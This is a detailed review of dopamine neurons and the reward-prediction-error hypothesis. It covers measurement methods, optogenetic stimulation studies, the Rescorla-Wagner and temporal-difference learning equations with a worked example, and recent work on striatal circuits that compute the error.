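# Dopamine, reward prediction error and reinforcement learning in the brain

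## Dopamine neurons and how their signals are measured

Dopamine is a chemical that a small population of neurons releases onto other neurons, changing how readily they fire and how strongly they connect to one another. Animals and people need it to move, to go after food and other rewards, and to learn where rewards come from. Losing dopamine neurons causes the slowness of Parkinson's disease. Addictive drugs all raise dopamine in the striatum, the main region that dopamine neurons supply.

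Recordings from monkeys showed that presumed dopamine neurons fire a short burst when a reward comes as a surprise, keep to their usual rate when a fully predicted reward arrives, and fall quiet when a predicted reward fails to come. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that an error signal behaves the same way in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. This signal, the reward prediction error, is the reward received, or newly expected, minus the reward predicted. The idea that dopamine carries it has organised most research on the subject since the 1990s. Researchers still dispute whether dopamine signals that error, and whether it signals anything else. Much of the dispute stems from differences in which neurons people recorded, how fast they sampled, and how strongly they manipulated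 the dopamine system in experiments.

In this field, a reward is any outcome an animal will work to get, such as food or water. The word does not mean pleasure. A cue is a sight, sound or smell that occurs before an outcome and can come to predict it.

### Where dopamine neurons sit and what they reach

Neuroanatomists divide dopamine neurons into nine groups, labelled A8 to A16 (Labouesse, Cola and Patriarchi, 2020, *GPCR-Based Dopamine Sensors*). Research on reward mostly concerns two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem: the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Both regions also contain other types of neurons. About 60 per cent of VTA neurons release dopamine (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023, *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*). Most of the rest release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, and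 a few release glutamate, the main excitatory one.

SNc neurons send their axons (output fibres) to the dorsal (upper) striatum, and VTA neurons send theirs mainly to the ventral (lower) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The striatum receives signals from nearly the whole cortex and is the input stage of the basal ganglia, a set of linked structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. Most striatal neurons are either D1 or D2 neurons, named after their dopamine receptors. D1 neurons begin the direct pathway through the basal ganglia, and D2 neurons begin the indirect pathway.

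VTA axons also reach the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and holding information in mind, but far more sparsely. One study of awake rats that Labouesse and colleagues cite found a background dopamine concentration of 5.8 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre) in the dorsal striatum, 4.5 in the nucleus accumbens and only 0.30 in the medial prefrontal cortex. A method that works well in the striatum may therefore fail to detect dopamine in the cortex.

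A dopamine synapse in the striatum is less than 0.6 micrometres across, but the standard estimate is that released dopamine diffuses 5 to 12 micrometres, past several neighbouring synapses. Many researchers have therefore treated dopamine as a signal broadcast to all the synapses in an area. More recent studies have found short-lived local hotspots of dopamine and many release sites that stay silent, which complicates that picture.

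Dopamine neurons usually fire a few spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second, but they also fire in bursts and pause. Phasic dopamine refers to these changes, which last a second or less, and tonic dopamine refers to the slowly varying background level. Both terms can describe either the neurons' firing or the concentration of dopamine outside the cells, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

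### Two kinds of conditioning and two kinds of control

In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue comes before an outcome regardless of what the animal does. Cohen, Haesler and colleagues (2012), in *Neuron-type-specific signals for reward and punishment in the ventral tegmental area*, gave mice an odour for one second and, after another second, delivered a large drop of water, a small drop, nothing, or a puff of air to the face, depending on the odour. Within two sessions, the mice were licking towards the spout before the water came, and they licked faster when the odour predicted the large drop.

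In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, at first with one press per pellet and eventually with an average of ten. An instrumental task can show how much an animal will do to get an outcome, as well as what it predicts, which a Pavlovian task also shows. Dopamine signals can differ between the two kinds of task.

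A rat that presses a lever for sucrose may be using model-free or model-based control. In model-free control, the rat relies on a stored value for pressing, an estimate of future reward learned from past rewards. In model-based control, it knows that the lever yields sucrose and uses that knowledge to work out whether pressing is worthwhile. To tell the two apart, experimenters let the rat eat sucrose away from the lever, then give it lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then return the rat to the lever and test it without sucrose. A model-based rat immediately presses less, whereas a purely model-free rat presses as before because nothing has corrected its stored value.

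### Recording single neurons

The methods for measuring dopamine differ enormously in speed, and no two of them register quite the same thing.

| Method | What it registers | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron recording | Spikes of one cell | About a millisecond |
| Microdialysis | Dopamine in the fluid around cells | One to many minutes |
| Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry | Changes in dopamine at the tip of a carbon fibre | About a tenth of a second |
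| Calcium photometry | Calcium in many dopamine cells or axons, a stand-in for firing | Tenths of a second |
| dLight and GRAB sensors | Dopamine binding at cell surfaces | Tens of milliseconds |
| PET | Competition between dopamine and a radioactive tracer | Tens of minutes |
| Functional MRI | Oxygen in the blood | Seconds |

An electrode close to a neuron records its individual spikes but does not directly show which chemical the neuron releases. For decades, researchers therefore identified dopamine neurons by their broad, three-phase spikes lasting more than 2 milliseconds and their firing rates below about 10 spikes per second.

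Ungless, Magill and Bolam (2004), in *Uniform Inhibition of Dopamine Neurons in the Ventral Tegmental Area by Aversive Stimuli*, tested how reliable that signature is. They recorded VTA neurons that met the standard criteria in anaesthetised rats, pinched a foot, then labelled each cell and stained it for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to make dopamine. Ten of the twelve labelled neurons that contained the enzyme slowed during the pinch, while four of the six that lacked it fired faster. Earlier studies had reported that 3 to 49 per cent of presumed dopamine neurons fire more in response to unpleasant events, which is hard to reconcile with theories that tie dopamine to reward. In this study, the neurons that fired more were not dopamine neurons. Because overall spike widths overlapped between the two groups, the researchers proposed a stricter rule, which accepts a neuron as dopaminergic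 only if at least 1.1 milliseconds pass between the start of its spike and the trough.

The stricter rule keeps out non-dopamine neurons, but it also excludes dopamine neurons with short spikes. *Reliability in the Identification of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, a 2010 study of the usual markers, notes that some VTA dopamine neurons have very short spikes and that the other indirect tests also fail for some cells. Dopamine neurons are a diverse population, and part of the uniformity reported in the early literature came from selecting cells by waveform. *Diversity of Dopaminergic Neural Circuits in Response to Drug Exposure*, a 2016 review, still recommended the 1.1-millisecond rule.

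Optogenetic tagging identifies dopamine neurons genetically. Cohen and colleagues used mice engineered so that a virus injected into the VTA would make only the dopamine neurons produce channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that lets charged particles into a cell when blue light strikes it. They then recorded neurons through fine wires beside an optical fibre. If a neuron fired within a few milliseconds of each flash, and its light-driven spikes matched its spontaneous ones almost exactly, they counted it as a dopamine neuron. Of 95 neurons in these mice, 26 met both criteria. The team had already sorted neurons into three types by activity alone, and all 26 belonged to the type that fired short bursts to cues and rewards. Most of their significant responses to the air puff were decreases in firing, but some were increases.

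The tagging test is strict, but a neuron that fails it may still be dopaminergic, because the virus or the light may not have reached the cell. Yields are also low. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, another tagging study, identified 72 neurons in 14 mice, about five per animal. More recent experiments, such as *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), use probes with many recording sites and shine the light on axons in the striatum instead of on the cell bodies. This shows where a tagged neuron projects and confirms that it is dopaminergic. The monkey recordings that led to the prediction-error hypothesis predate tagging and identified dopamine neurons by spike shape.

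### Sampling the chemical

Microdialysis measures dopamine directly. Researchers implant a thin probe with a porous membrane, pump fluid through it, and analyse the molecules that seep in. The analysis reliably separates dopamine from close relatives such as noradrenaline and gives a background concentration. But the probe is about 200 micrometres wide and damages the tissue around it, and each sample typically takes minutes to collect. That is too slow to pick out a burst lasting a fifth of a second, or to distinguish dopamine released by a cue from dopamine released by the reward that follows.

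Microdialysis is slow, and the dopamine levels it measured in the nucleus accumbens rose and fell with movement and other signs of motivation. Many researchers concluded that slow changes in tonic dopamine convey motivation while fast bursts drive learning. In *What does dopamine mean?*, Berke (2018) argues that a slow measurement does not show that the signal itself is slow. When his group sped microdialysis up to one sample a minute while rats worked for rewards, dopamine still fluctuated as fast as they sampled it. With a faster method, they saw dopamine rise within each trial as the rat neared its reward, then drop as the rat consumed it. Averaging those rises over a minute reproduces the link between tonic dopamine and the rate of reward, without a separate slow signal. Berke adds that the tonic firing of dopamine neurons does not change with motivation.

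The faster method was fast-scan cyclic voltammetry. Researchers sweep the voltage of a carbon fibre 7 micrometres thick through a set range many times a second. Dopamine at the fibre's surface loses and regains electrons at characteristic voltages, producing a current that researchers can convert to a concentration. Voltammetry cannot distinguish dopamine from noradrenaline, which matters little in the striatum, where noradrenaline is scarce, but a great deal in the prefrontal cortex. Because the method relies on subtracting a background current, it measures changes in dopamine concentration rather than absolute levels.

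Subtracting the dopamine level before a cue can mislead. Suppose that level is 8 units when a rat's expectation of reward is high and 4 when it is low, and the cue raises dopamine to 10 in both cases. After subtraction, the cue seems to evoke a response of 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. The response appears larger when the reward is less expected, as a prediction error would be, even though dopamine reached the same level both times. Berke reports this pattern in his group's data and warns that it could affect any method that reports relative changes.

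### Measuring with light

In calcium photometry, dopamine neurons produce a protein such as GCaMP that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does with each spike, and an optical fibre collects the light. Researchers can place the fibre over the cell bodies, or over the axons in one target region to follow the neurons that supply it. Because the fibre pools light from many cells into one trace, the method cannot distinguish a large response in a few cells from a small response in many.

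Calcium is used as a proxy for firing, but firing does not fully determine dopamine release, because other neurons act directly on the ends of dopamine axons. According to Berke, the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, can alter dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens even when the VTA is inactive, and neurons within the striatum that release acetylcholine can rapidly control it too. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, reported a mismatch between firing and release in behaving rats. Berke also notes that researchers have mostly recorded cell bodies in head-fixed animals during Pavlovian tasks, but have mostly measured release in animals that move about and work for their rewards, so some of the disagreement between laboratories may come from the tasks. Labouesse and colleagues found a close match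 between calcium in dopamine axons and release in the accumbens during a reward task. This gives only limited support for recordings at the cell body, since local inputs can alter calcium in the axon as well.

Genetically encoded dopamine sensors, the most widely used tools today, measure dopamine release itself. Each sensor is a dopamine receptor (D1 in the dLight family, D2 in the GRAB-DA family) with a fluorescent protein inserted, so it brightens when dopamine binds. Users have to trade sensitivity against range. GRAB-DA2m is half occupied at 90 nanomolar dopamine, dLight1.2 at 765 and dLight1.3b at about 1,600. GRAB-DA2m suits regions with sparse dopamine input, but because it binds so tightly, it may capture dopamine that would otherwise reach natural receptors. dLight1.3b works well in the striatum, which indicates that brief, local concentrations there rise far above the few nanomolar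 measured by microdialysis.

Genetically encoded fluorescent sensors such as dLight spread over the whole cell surface, including places with no natural receptors, and drugs that act on dopamine receptors also act on them. *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum measured by a genetically-encoded fluorescent sensor* (2023) used dLight and voltammetry together in slices of mouse brain. The two methods gave comparable results, but their signals responded differently to cocaine and other drugs that block the removal of dopamine.

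A dopamine sensor's brightness also depends on how much sensor the cells have made, fades as light bleaches the protein, and shifts with movement and blood flow. Researchers therefore report it as a change from a recent baseline, which removes any change slower than the baseline window. Lodder, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute measurement of fast and slow neuronal signals with fluorescence lifetime photometry*, avoided this by measuring how long the sensor takes to give off light after a laser pulse, a delay of a few billionths of a second that does not depend on the amount of sensor. This let them follow phasic and tonic dopamine in the same recording. When mice received foot shocks over four minutes, the nucleus accumbens showed almost no phasic response, but its background dopamine fell, then recovered within about a minute of the last shock. In the tail of the striatum, its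 rearmost part, each shock evoked a large burst and the background rose.

Slow changes do occur, then, and in the accumbens at least they were not averages of fast ones. This limits how far Berke's argument applies beyond rats working for reward. The direction of the slow change is also puzzling. Microdialysis studies had found that dopamine rose when animals learned to fear or avoid a shock, while fast methods had found that phasic release was suppressed. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013) proposed that both happen at once. The drop that Lodder and colleagues saw does not fit that proposal easily, though their shocks came without warning, while the earlier animals had cues to learn from.

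### Measuring dopamine in people

Almost none of these methods is suitable for healthy people. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors, usually D2. When dopamine rises, it competes for the same receptors, so less tracer binds and the scanner detects the drop. PET therefore measures a change in dopamine, but each scan combines tens of minutes into a single map, so it is far better for studying the effects of drugs than the response to a single cue.

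Functional MRI is faster, but it tracks blood oxygen rather than dopamine. Blood oxygen changes over several seconds as nearby neurons become more active. A signal in the striatum that resembles a prediction error could therefore reflect dopamine release, input from the cortex, or the striatum's own processing.

### Switching neurons on, and how strongly

Measurement alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning, so researchers also use optogenetics, in which light makes dopamine neurons fire through the protein channelrhodopsin or silences them through a related protein. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) noted that a natural reward that is better than expected raises firing for only about 200 milliseconds, and found that imitating this brief activation was enough to reinforce an action in mice.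 Many experiments have used much stronger light because strong stimulation gives large effects. For example, in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice working for stimulation of the SNc did not tire of it as they did of food.

However, strong stimulation may have a different kind of effect from weaker stimulation. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) measured how dopamine axons in the accumbens responded to an unexpected drop of sweetened water, and used that response as a reference for their light stimulation. One group of mice received pulses that evoked 1.4 times the reference response. Another received pulses of a strength common in the field, which evoked 5.5 times the reference response. In both groups, the pulses followed a flash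 of light that the mice had not previously learned about. After five daily sessions of about 150 trials, the flash evoked dopamine in the strongly stimulated mice but not in the others.

In another experiment, the team paired the water with stimulation only on trials when a mouse had licked in anticipation. Pulses that roughly doubled the natural response left these mice licking less in anticipation than mice given the same pulses on trials without licking. Much larger pulses on licking trials made mice lick more than unstimulated mice. The groups were small, with four to six mice each, but the reversal of the effect with stronger stimulation is hard to dismiss.

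Millard and colleagues varied the frequency instead, giving rats one-second trains at 20 pulses a second, near the natural firing rate in a burst, or at 50. Rats pressed a lever for the 50-pulse train about as hard as for sucrose pellets. They pressed readily for the 20-pulse train when one press was enough but gave up when it took five or ten, which probably explains why Kim and colleagues could find reinforcement with a gentle signal. The researchers also paired a new sound with a light that already predicted food. Rats normally learn nothing about the sound in this situation, but rats that received the 20-pulse train along with the food learned about it. An experimenter who had tried only the 50-pulse train might have concluded that the natural signal is itself a reward. Even the 20-pulse train was not quite natural, because it lasted a full second, while the researchers estimate that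 a real burst lasts perhaps 300 to 600 milliseconds.

The best current practice is to measure dopamine release during a natural reward, then adjust the stimulation to match it. For *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety* (2025), researchers recorded dopamine release in the accumbens while mice drank a rich liquid food and a diluted one, then adjusted the light until the diluted food produced the same release as the rich one. Even a matched pulse reproduces only the average response, because the light activates all the neurons it reaches together, including those that a real reward would not have activated.

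## Reward prediction error and temporal-difference learning

The rats that learned about a redundant sound in the experiment by Millard and colleagues departed from a pattern called blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in the late 1960s. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a typical case, in which a rat that already expects food after a light learns nothing about a sound added to the light before the same food.

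On the combined trials, the sound came before food just as reliably as the light did, so closeness in time cannot be enough for learning. The rat learns only if the outcome differs from what it expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) adds that rats do learn about the new cue if experimenters change the amount of food or its sensory properties.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into an equation. After each trial, every cue that was present changes its associative strength V, a measure of how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome:

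ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. Suppose λ is 1 and the light's strength has already reached 1. When the sound is added with a strength of 0, the term in brackets is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound gains no strength. If the experimenter doubles the food so that λ becomes 2, the term rises to 1 and both cues gain strength.

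### From trials to moments

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent how long before the reward a cue appears. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns that a light predicts food, then hears a sound followed by the light without food, and begins to respond to the sound. The rule fails here because it allows a trial without food only to weaken a response.

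Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved both problems in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects its predictions from moment to moment. The learner passes through a series of states, each of which represents its situation at one moment. The value of a state is the total future reward the learner expects from it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

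The reward on leaving the state is r₀, the reward one step later is r₁, and so on. E denotes the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its full worth, and a reward two steps later counts for 0.81.

To check a value directly, a learner would have to wait for every later reward and remember which state it was checking. TD learning avoids this because, by the definition above, a state's value should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the two sides do not match, the learner has an error that it can use immediately:

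δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) is the prediction the learner held a moment ago, r is the reward that has just arrived, and γV(next state) is the discounted prediction it holds now. The error δ is therefore positive if the learner receives an unpredicted reward or if its prospects improve before any reward arrives. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to the old value, so V(state) becomes V(state) + αδ. If a trial consists of one state with nothing after it, δ reduces to r − V, the Rescorla-Wagner error for a single cue. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the learner reached it.

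Suppose a cue starts state 1, states 2 and 3 follow, and a reward of 1 arrives at the end of state 3. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The cue comes without warning, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error at cue | Error entering state 2 | Error entering state 3 | Error at reward | Values of states 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
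|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101, 0.45, 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.253, 0.619, 0.938 |
| After training | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

On trial 1 the reward is completely unexpected, and only state 3 gains value. On trial 2 the learner moves from state 2, worth 0, into state 3, now worth 0.5, which produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before any reward arrives. In this way the largest error moves backwards, reaching the entry to state 3 on trial 3, the entry to state 2 on trial 5 and the cue on trial 6.

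After training, the cue produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because it is unpredicted and raises the learner's expectation of reward. The reward produces no error. If the reward does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The statement that dopamine is the TD error combines four claims: that dopamine activity has the form of a TD error, that a circuit in the brain computes that error, that the signal causes the learning TD specifies, and that dopamine signals nothing else.

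Any one of these could be false while the others are true. A signal can follow the TD error closely without causing any learning. Dopamine could also drive learning in the way TD specifies while carrying information about movement or danger. Recordings can test the form of the signal, and recording combined with stimulation can test for a circuit. To show that the signal causes learning, researchers have to change it and see what the animal learns.

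### The form of the signal

Schultz and colleagues drew on recordings from monkeys that had learned to touch a lever for a drop of juice when a small light came on. Over several days of training, the neurons stopped firing a burst after the juice and began firing one when the light came on. If the monkey made a mistake and received nothing, firing dropped when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. These responses match the trained errors in the table, which are positive at the cue, zero at the reward and negative when the reward is missing.

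Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons, but these percentages do not measure how well the TD equation fitted the neurons' firing. The researchers compared the recordings with a simulation in which one cue predicted a reward 20 time steps later. So that the simulated learner could track time, they represented the cue as a series of separate signals, one for each step since it came on, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over time.

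Bayer and Glimcher (2005) quantified the comparison in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. Two monkeys had to shift their gaze to a target at some point in a four-second trial, and they earned a reward only if they did so within a certain interval. The reward grew from 0.20 to 0.28 millilitres towards the end of the interval. About every hundred trials the interval moved without warning, so the monkeys kept receiving rewards of different sizes. For each of 50 neurons, the researchers used regression to find which combination of the current reward and the ten before it best predicted firing just after the reward was due.

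TD learning and the Rescorla-Wagner rule make the same prediction here. If the learner updates a single value by a fraction α of each error, that value is a weighted average of past rewards, and each reward counts for (1 − α) times as much as the one after it. With α at 0.7, the weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063 for the three most recent rewards. An error-coding neuron should therefore respond positively to the current reward and negatively to earlier ones, with the negative weights shrinking quickly. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons, and the weights across the population followed this pattern, with a best-fitting α of 0.7. The regression did not assume a learning rule, which makes the match more convincing. Still, reward history explained only 29 per cent of the variation in firing for the average neuron.

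The match failed when the reward was well below average. The neurons then stopped firing, however large the shortfall. They usually fired about 5.3 spikes per second, or less than one spike in the 150 milliseconds the researchers analysed, so their firing could not fall much further. Bayer and Glimcher noted that nearly all the large shortfalls were trials with no reward, and that neurons might signal the size of a shortfall in another way, such as through the gaps between their spikes.

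This limit can also make averaged recordings misleading. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, considered rewards that arrive only some of the time, so that positive and negative errors persist. Because dopamine neurons have so little room to signal negative errors, the two do not cancel when researchers average across trials. This produces an apparent rise in activity as the reward approaches, which other researchers had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty.

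Bayer and Glimcher also found that the neurons' error signal did not predict how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. The monkeys were highly trained and seemed to follow a fixed search strategy. Dopamine neurons can evidently keep producing an error-like signal while the animal chooses its actions by other means.

In *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015) found that expectation is subtracted from the reward response of dopamine neurons in mice. It does not divide the response, although division is, if anything, the more common operation in the brain. They recorded from optogenetically tagged dopamine neurons in five mice while giving them drops of water from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, sometimes without warning and sometimes after an odour that signalled when water would come but not how much. The odour lowered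 the response by about the same amount at every drop size, whereas division would have lowered it more for large drops than for small ones. Individually, 35 of the 40 neurons followed this subtractive pattern.

TD learning also needs a single scale for comparing different prospects. Monkey dopamine neurons respond more strongly to cues that predict larger or more probable rewards. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, the responses do not differ between a large, unlikely reward and a small, likely one with the same average payoff. The responses also weaken as the predicted reward is delayed (temporal discounting), which suggests that the scale is subjective.

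Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, found that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to reward cues and rewards after a demanding action than after an easier one. TD learning can accommodate this if r is what the reward is worth to the animal at that moment. But if r can take any value, the theory will fit almost any recording, so researchers need a separate measure of worth. The monkeys also learned faster after the demanding action, which is some independent evidence that the reward was worth more to them. How the brain determines a reward's value is still unclear, as Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa (2026) in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

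Many of these results show that dopamine neurons compare a reward with a prediction of that reward, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule would also explain. Other recordings, from monkeys doing a task with several steps, test what TD learning adds. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the discounted total of future rewards was highest near the middle. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, reports that dopamine responses closely followed the TD error calculated from that total, and calls this the most complete match with the TD model up to that time.

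The backward movement of the error in the table is a more distinctive prediction, and for years researchers looked for it without success. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, found it in seven untrained mice. The mice smelled an odour for one second and received water two seconds later, while a sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum. Early in learning, dopamine tended to peak late in the wait. In every mouse, the peak then moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial, a rate of one second per 250 trials, until it settled.

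Movement is unlikely to explain the shift, because the mice's anticipatory licking came after the dopamine peak and the timing of the licking did not shift consistently. The peak also moved earlier, and did so faster, when well-trained mice learned that an odour that used to predict nothing now predicted water. When these mice learned about a new odour, dopamine rose twice, once at the odour and once later in the wait, and only the later rise shifted.

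Amo and colleagues think earlier experiments missed the shift because they used shorter delays with slow sensors, or animals with long training. In their simulations, the moving error can be small at any one moment, and a slow sensor makes the error easier to see by summing it over time.

When the journal version appeared, Medical Xpress (2022) quoted the researchers as saying they had established "a long-sought link" between dopamine and TD learning. But some versions of TD learning predict no gradual shift. In some, the learner keeps an eligibility trace, a short-lived mark on recently active synapses that lets a later signal change them. With a long enough trace, the error at the reward can update all three states in the table at once, so the cue response grows without a wave of errors in between. A learner that treats the whole delay as one state would not show the wave either. The shift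 therefore supports TD learning, but its absence would not have counted against the theory as a whole.

The time course of learning fits the model less well. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, a 2017 study of mice, the ventral striatum's dopamine response to predicted water fell within a single session, while the response to the odour cue took weeks to grow. Some lag is expected, because in the table the error at the reward halves twice before the cue produces any error. A lag of weeks is much harder to explain, especially since the mice learned to lick in anticipation long before the cue response developed.

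Even so, researchers have found the basic pattern many times. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites about two dozen papers in support of it, and Dudhabhate and Costa describe it as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They add that it is clearest in VTA neurons that project to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. They also say that dopamine signals mostly match simple TD learning in tasks that it can solve.

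### A circuit that takes differences

According to Schultz and colleagues, a brain that uses TD errors needs a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to where the predictions are stored. They assumed that the VTA received the change in prediction already computed, and they could not say which neurons computed it.

Eshel and colleagues found one source of the expectation that dopamine neurons subtract. GABA neurons in the VTA fire steadily while a mouse waits for a reward, and fire more when it expects a larger one. The researchers used light to make these neurons fire about 10 more spikes per second while mice received unexpected water. Neighbouring neurons, which the researchers took to be dopamine neurons, responded less, and the reduction was again subtractive. When they silenced the GABA neurons around the time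 of an expected reward, the response to the reward partly recovered. In six other mice, they activated the GABA neurons on both sides of the brain during trials with one odour. The mice came to lick less for that odour than for another that predicted the same amount of water, even on test trials without light.

These experiments explain the minus sign at the moment of reward, but leave open how the brain compares one moment's prediction with the next. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* addresses that comparison. The researchers first removed natural reward from the experiment, because water or food engages learning throughout the brain. Mice smelled one of two odours. After one of them, the researchers used light to activate dopamine axons in the lateral (outer) part of the nucleus accumbens, leaving out the stimulation on a quarter of these trials. For each mouse,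 they matched the strength of the stimulation to the dopamine released by an 8-microlitre drop of water.

During up to 30 days of training, five mice gradually developed the main signs of a TD error. Dopamine rose after the odour that predicted stimulation, dipped when expected stimulation did not come, and responded less to predicted than to unpredicted stimulation. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not show these changes. Single dopamine neurons also showed the cue response and the dip, and the neural changes appeared even in mice whose movements did not change.

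The responses to the odour and to the missing stimulation were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. The researchers suggest that their stimulation, which was brief and limited to one side of the brain, may have been too weak to produce larger responses, or may have lacked something that normally accompanies a real reward. The experiment shows that local dopamine release can start this kind of learning, but it accounts for only a small part of the response in an ordinary trained animal. The small size of the responses may help explain why Coddington and colleagues, who used stimulation close to natural strength for only five sessions, did not see dopamine respond to their cue.

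The learning also changed the striatum. Neurons in the lateral accumbens fired more after the odour that predicted stimulation and stayed more active throughout the trial, much as a value signal would. The increase occurred in D1 but not D2 neurons. D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself, as expected of a value signal, which reflects what the animal predicts and not what it has just received.

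The researchers then asked whether D1 activity alone could produce the error pattern. In mice that had not had this training, they used light to activate D1 neurons in seven patterns while recording dopamine. Two were trains at 20 pulses per second, lasting one and two seconds. Two were ramps, one rising from 0 to 40 pulses per second and the other falling from 40 to 0. The other three were trains lasting three seconds, at 5, 10 and 20 pulses per second. If dopamine neurons compute a TD error from D1 activity, they should respond to changes in that activity, with a burst when it starts and a dip when it stops.

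Dopamine rose at the start of each light train and fell at the end, and it changed more with faster trains. It rose only a little during the upward ramp, then dropped sharply when the ramp stopped. The downward ramp began with a large dopamine burst, followed by a long decrease. The activity of the D1 neurons followed the light. The dopamine burst is surprising because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some of them connect directly to the VTA. It peaked 50 to 100 milliseconds after the light came on, so the D1 neurons probably act by inhibiting other inhibitory cells, possibly including the VTA GABA neurons that Eshel and colleagues studied.

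The TD error differs slightly from a pure rate of change. As the time steps in the TD equation become very short, it turns into:

δ = r + dV/dt + (ln γ)V

Because γ is less than 1, ln γ is negative, so a value that stays constant without reward gives a negative error. A pure rate of change would be zero. A correct prediction should rise as the reward gets nearer, so a constant value means that the animal has waited and the reward has come no closer. During the three-second trains, dopamine settled below its starting level, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger, as the TD equation predicts.

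The researchers described the link from D1 neurons to dopamine as a biphasic filter, which adds very recent D1 activity and subtracts slightly older activity. A model without a difference step failed, and using more than one did not improve the predictions. On data not used for fitting, the single-step model explained 81 per cent of the variation in dopamine release and 69 per cent of the variation in dopamine neurons' spikes. It did worse with γ fixed at 1.

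The balance between the filter's positive and negative parts gives an estimate of γ, which was 0.53 per second for the dopamine neurons that project to the lateral accumbens. At that rate, a reward two seconds away is worth about 0.28 of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 0.04. An earlier study of dopamine neurons in mice waiting for rewards estimated γ at 0.56, but another estimated about 0.9, at which a reward five seconds away would still be worth 0.59. The researchers propose that the circuit's balance of excitation and inhibition sets how patient an animal is. They did not compare the filter with the choices of individual mice, so it is still a hypothesis that the γ estimated from the neural response also governs how much the animal values a delayed reward.

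They also tested whether the lateral accumbens contributes when mice learn from real water. Injecting the region with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, greatly increased the response of VTA dopamine neurons to predicted water and reduced their response to the odour that predicted it. Their responses to unexpected water and new odours did not change. This is the pattern one would expect if the mice had lost their prediction of the reward, and the effect was much larger than with artificial conditioning. But the drug silences all the neurons it reaches, so this experiment does not show that the D1 neurons supply the prediction.

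The same biphasic relationship held when the researchers stimulated D1 neurons in two parts of the dorsal striatum, which suggests that the comparison is a common feature of these circuits. Naoshige Uchida of Harvard is an author of this study and of the two by Eshel and Amo, so replication by other laboratories would be especially valuable. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Mesa that other brain regions may have contributed because the mice were awake. Costa also said that evidence that the mice's choices changed would strengthen the case.

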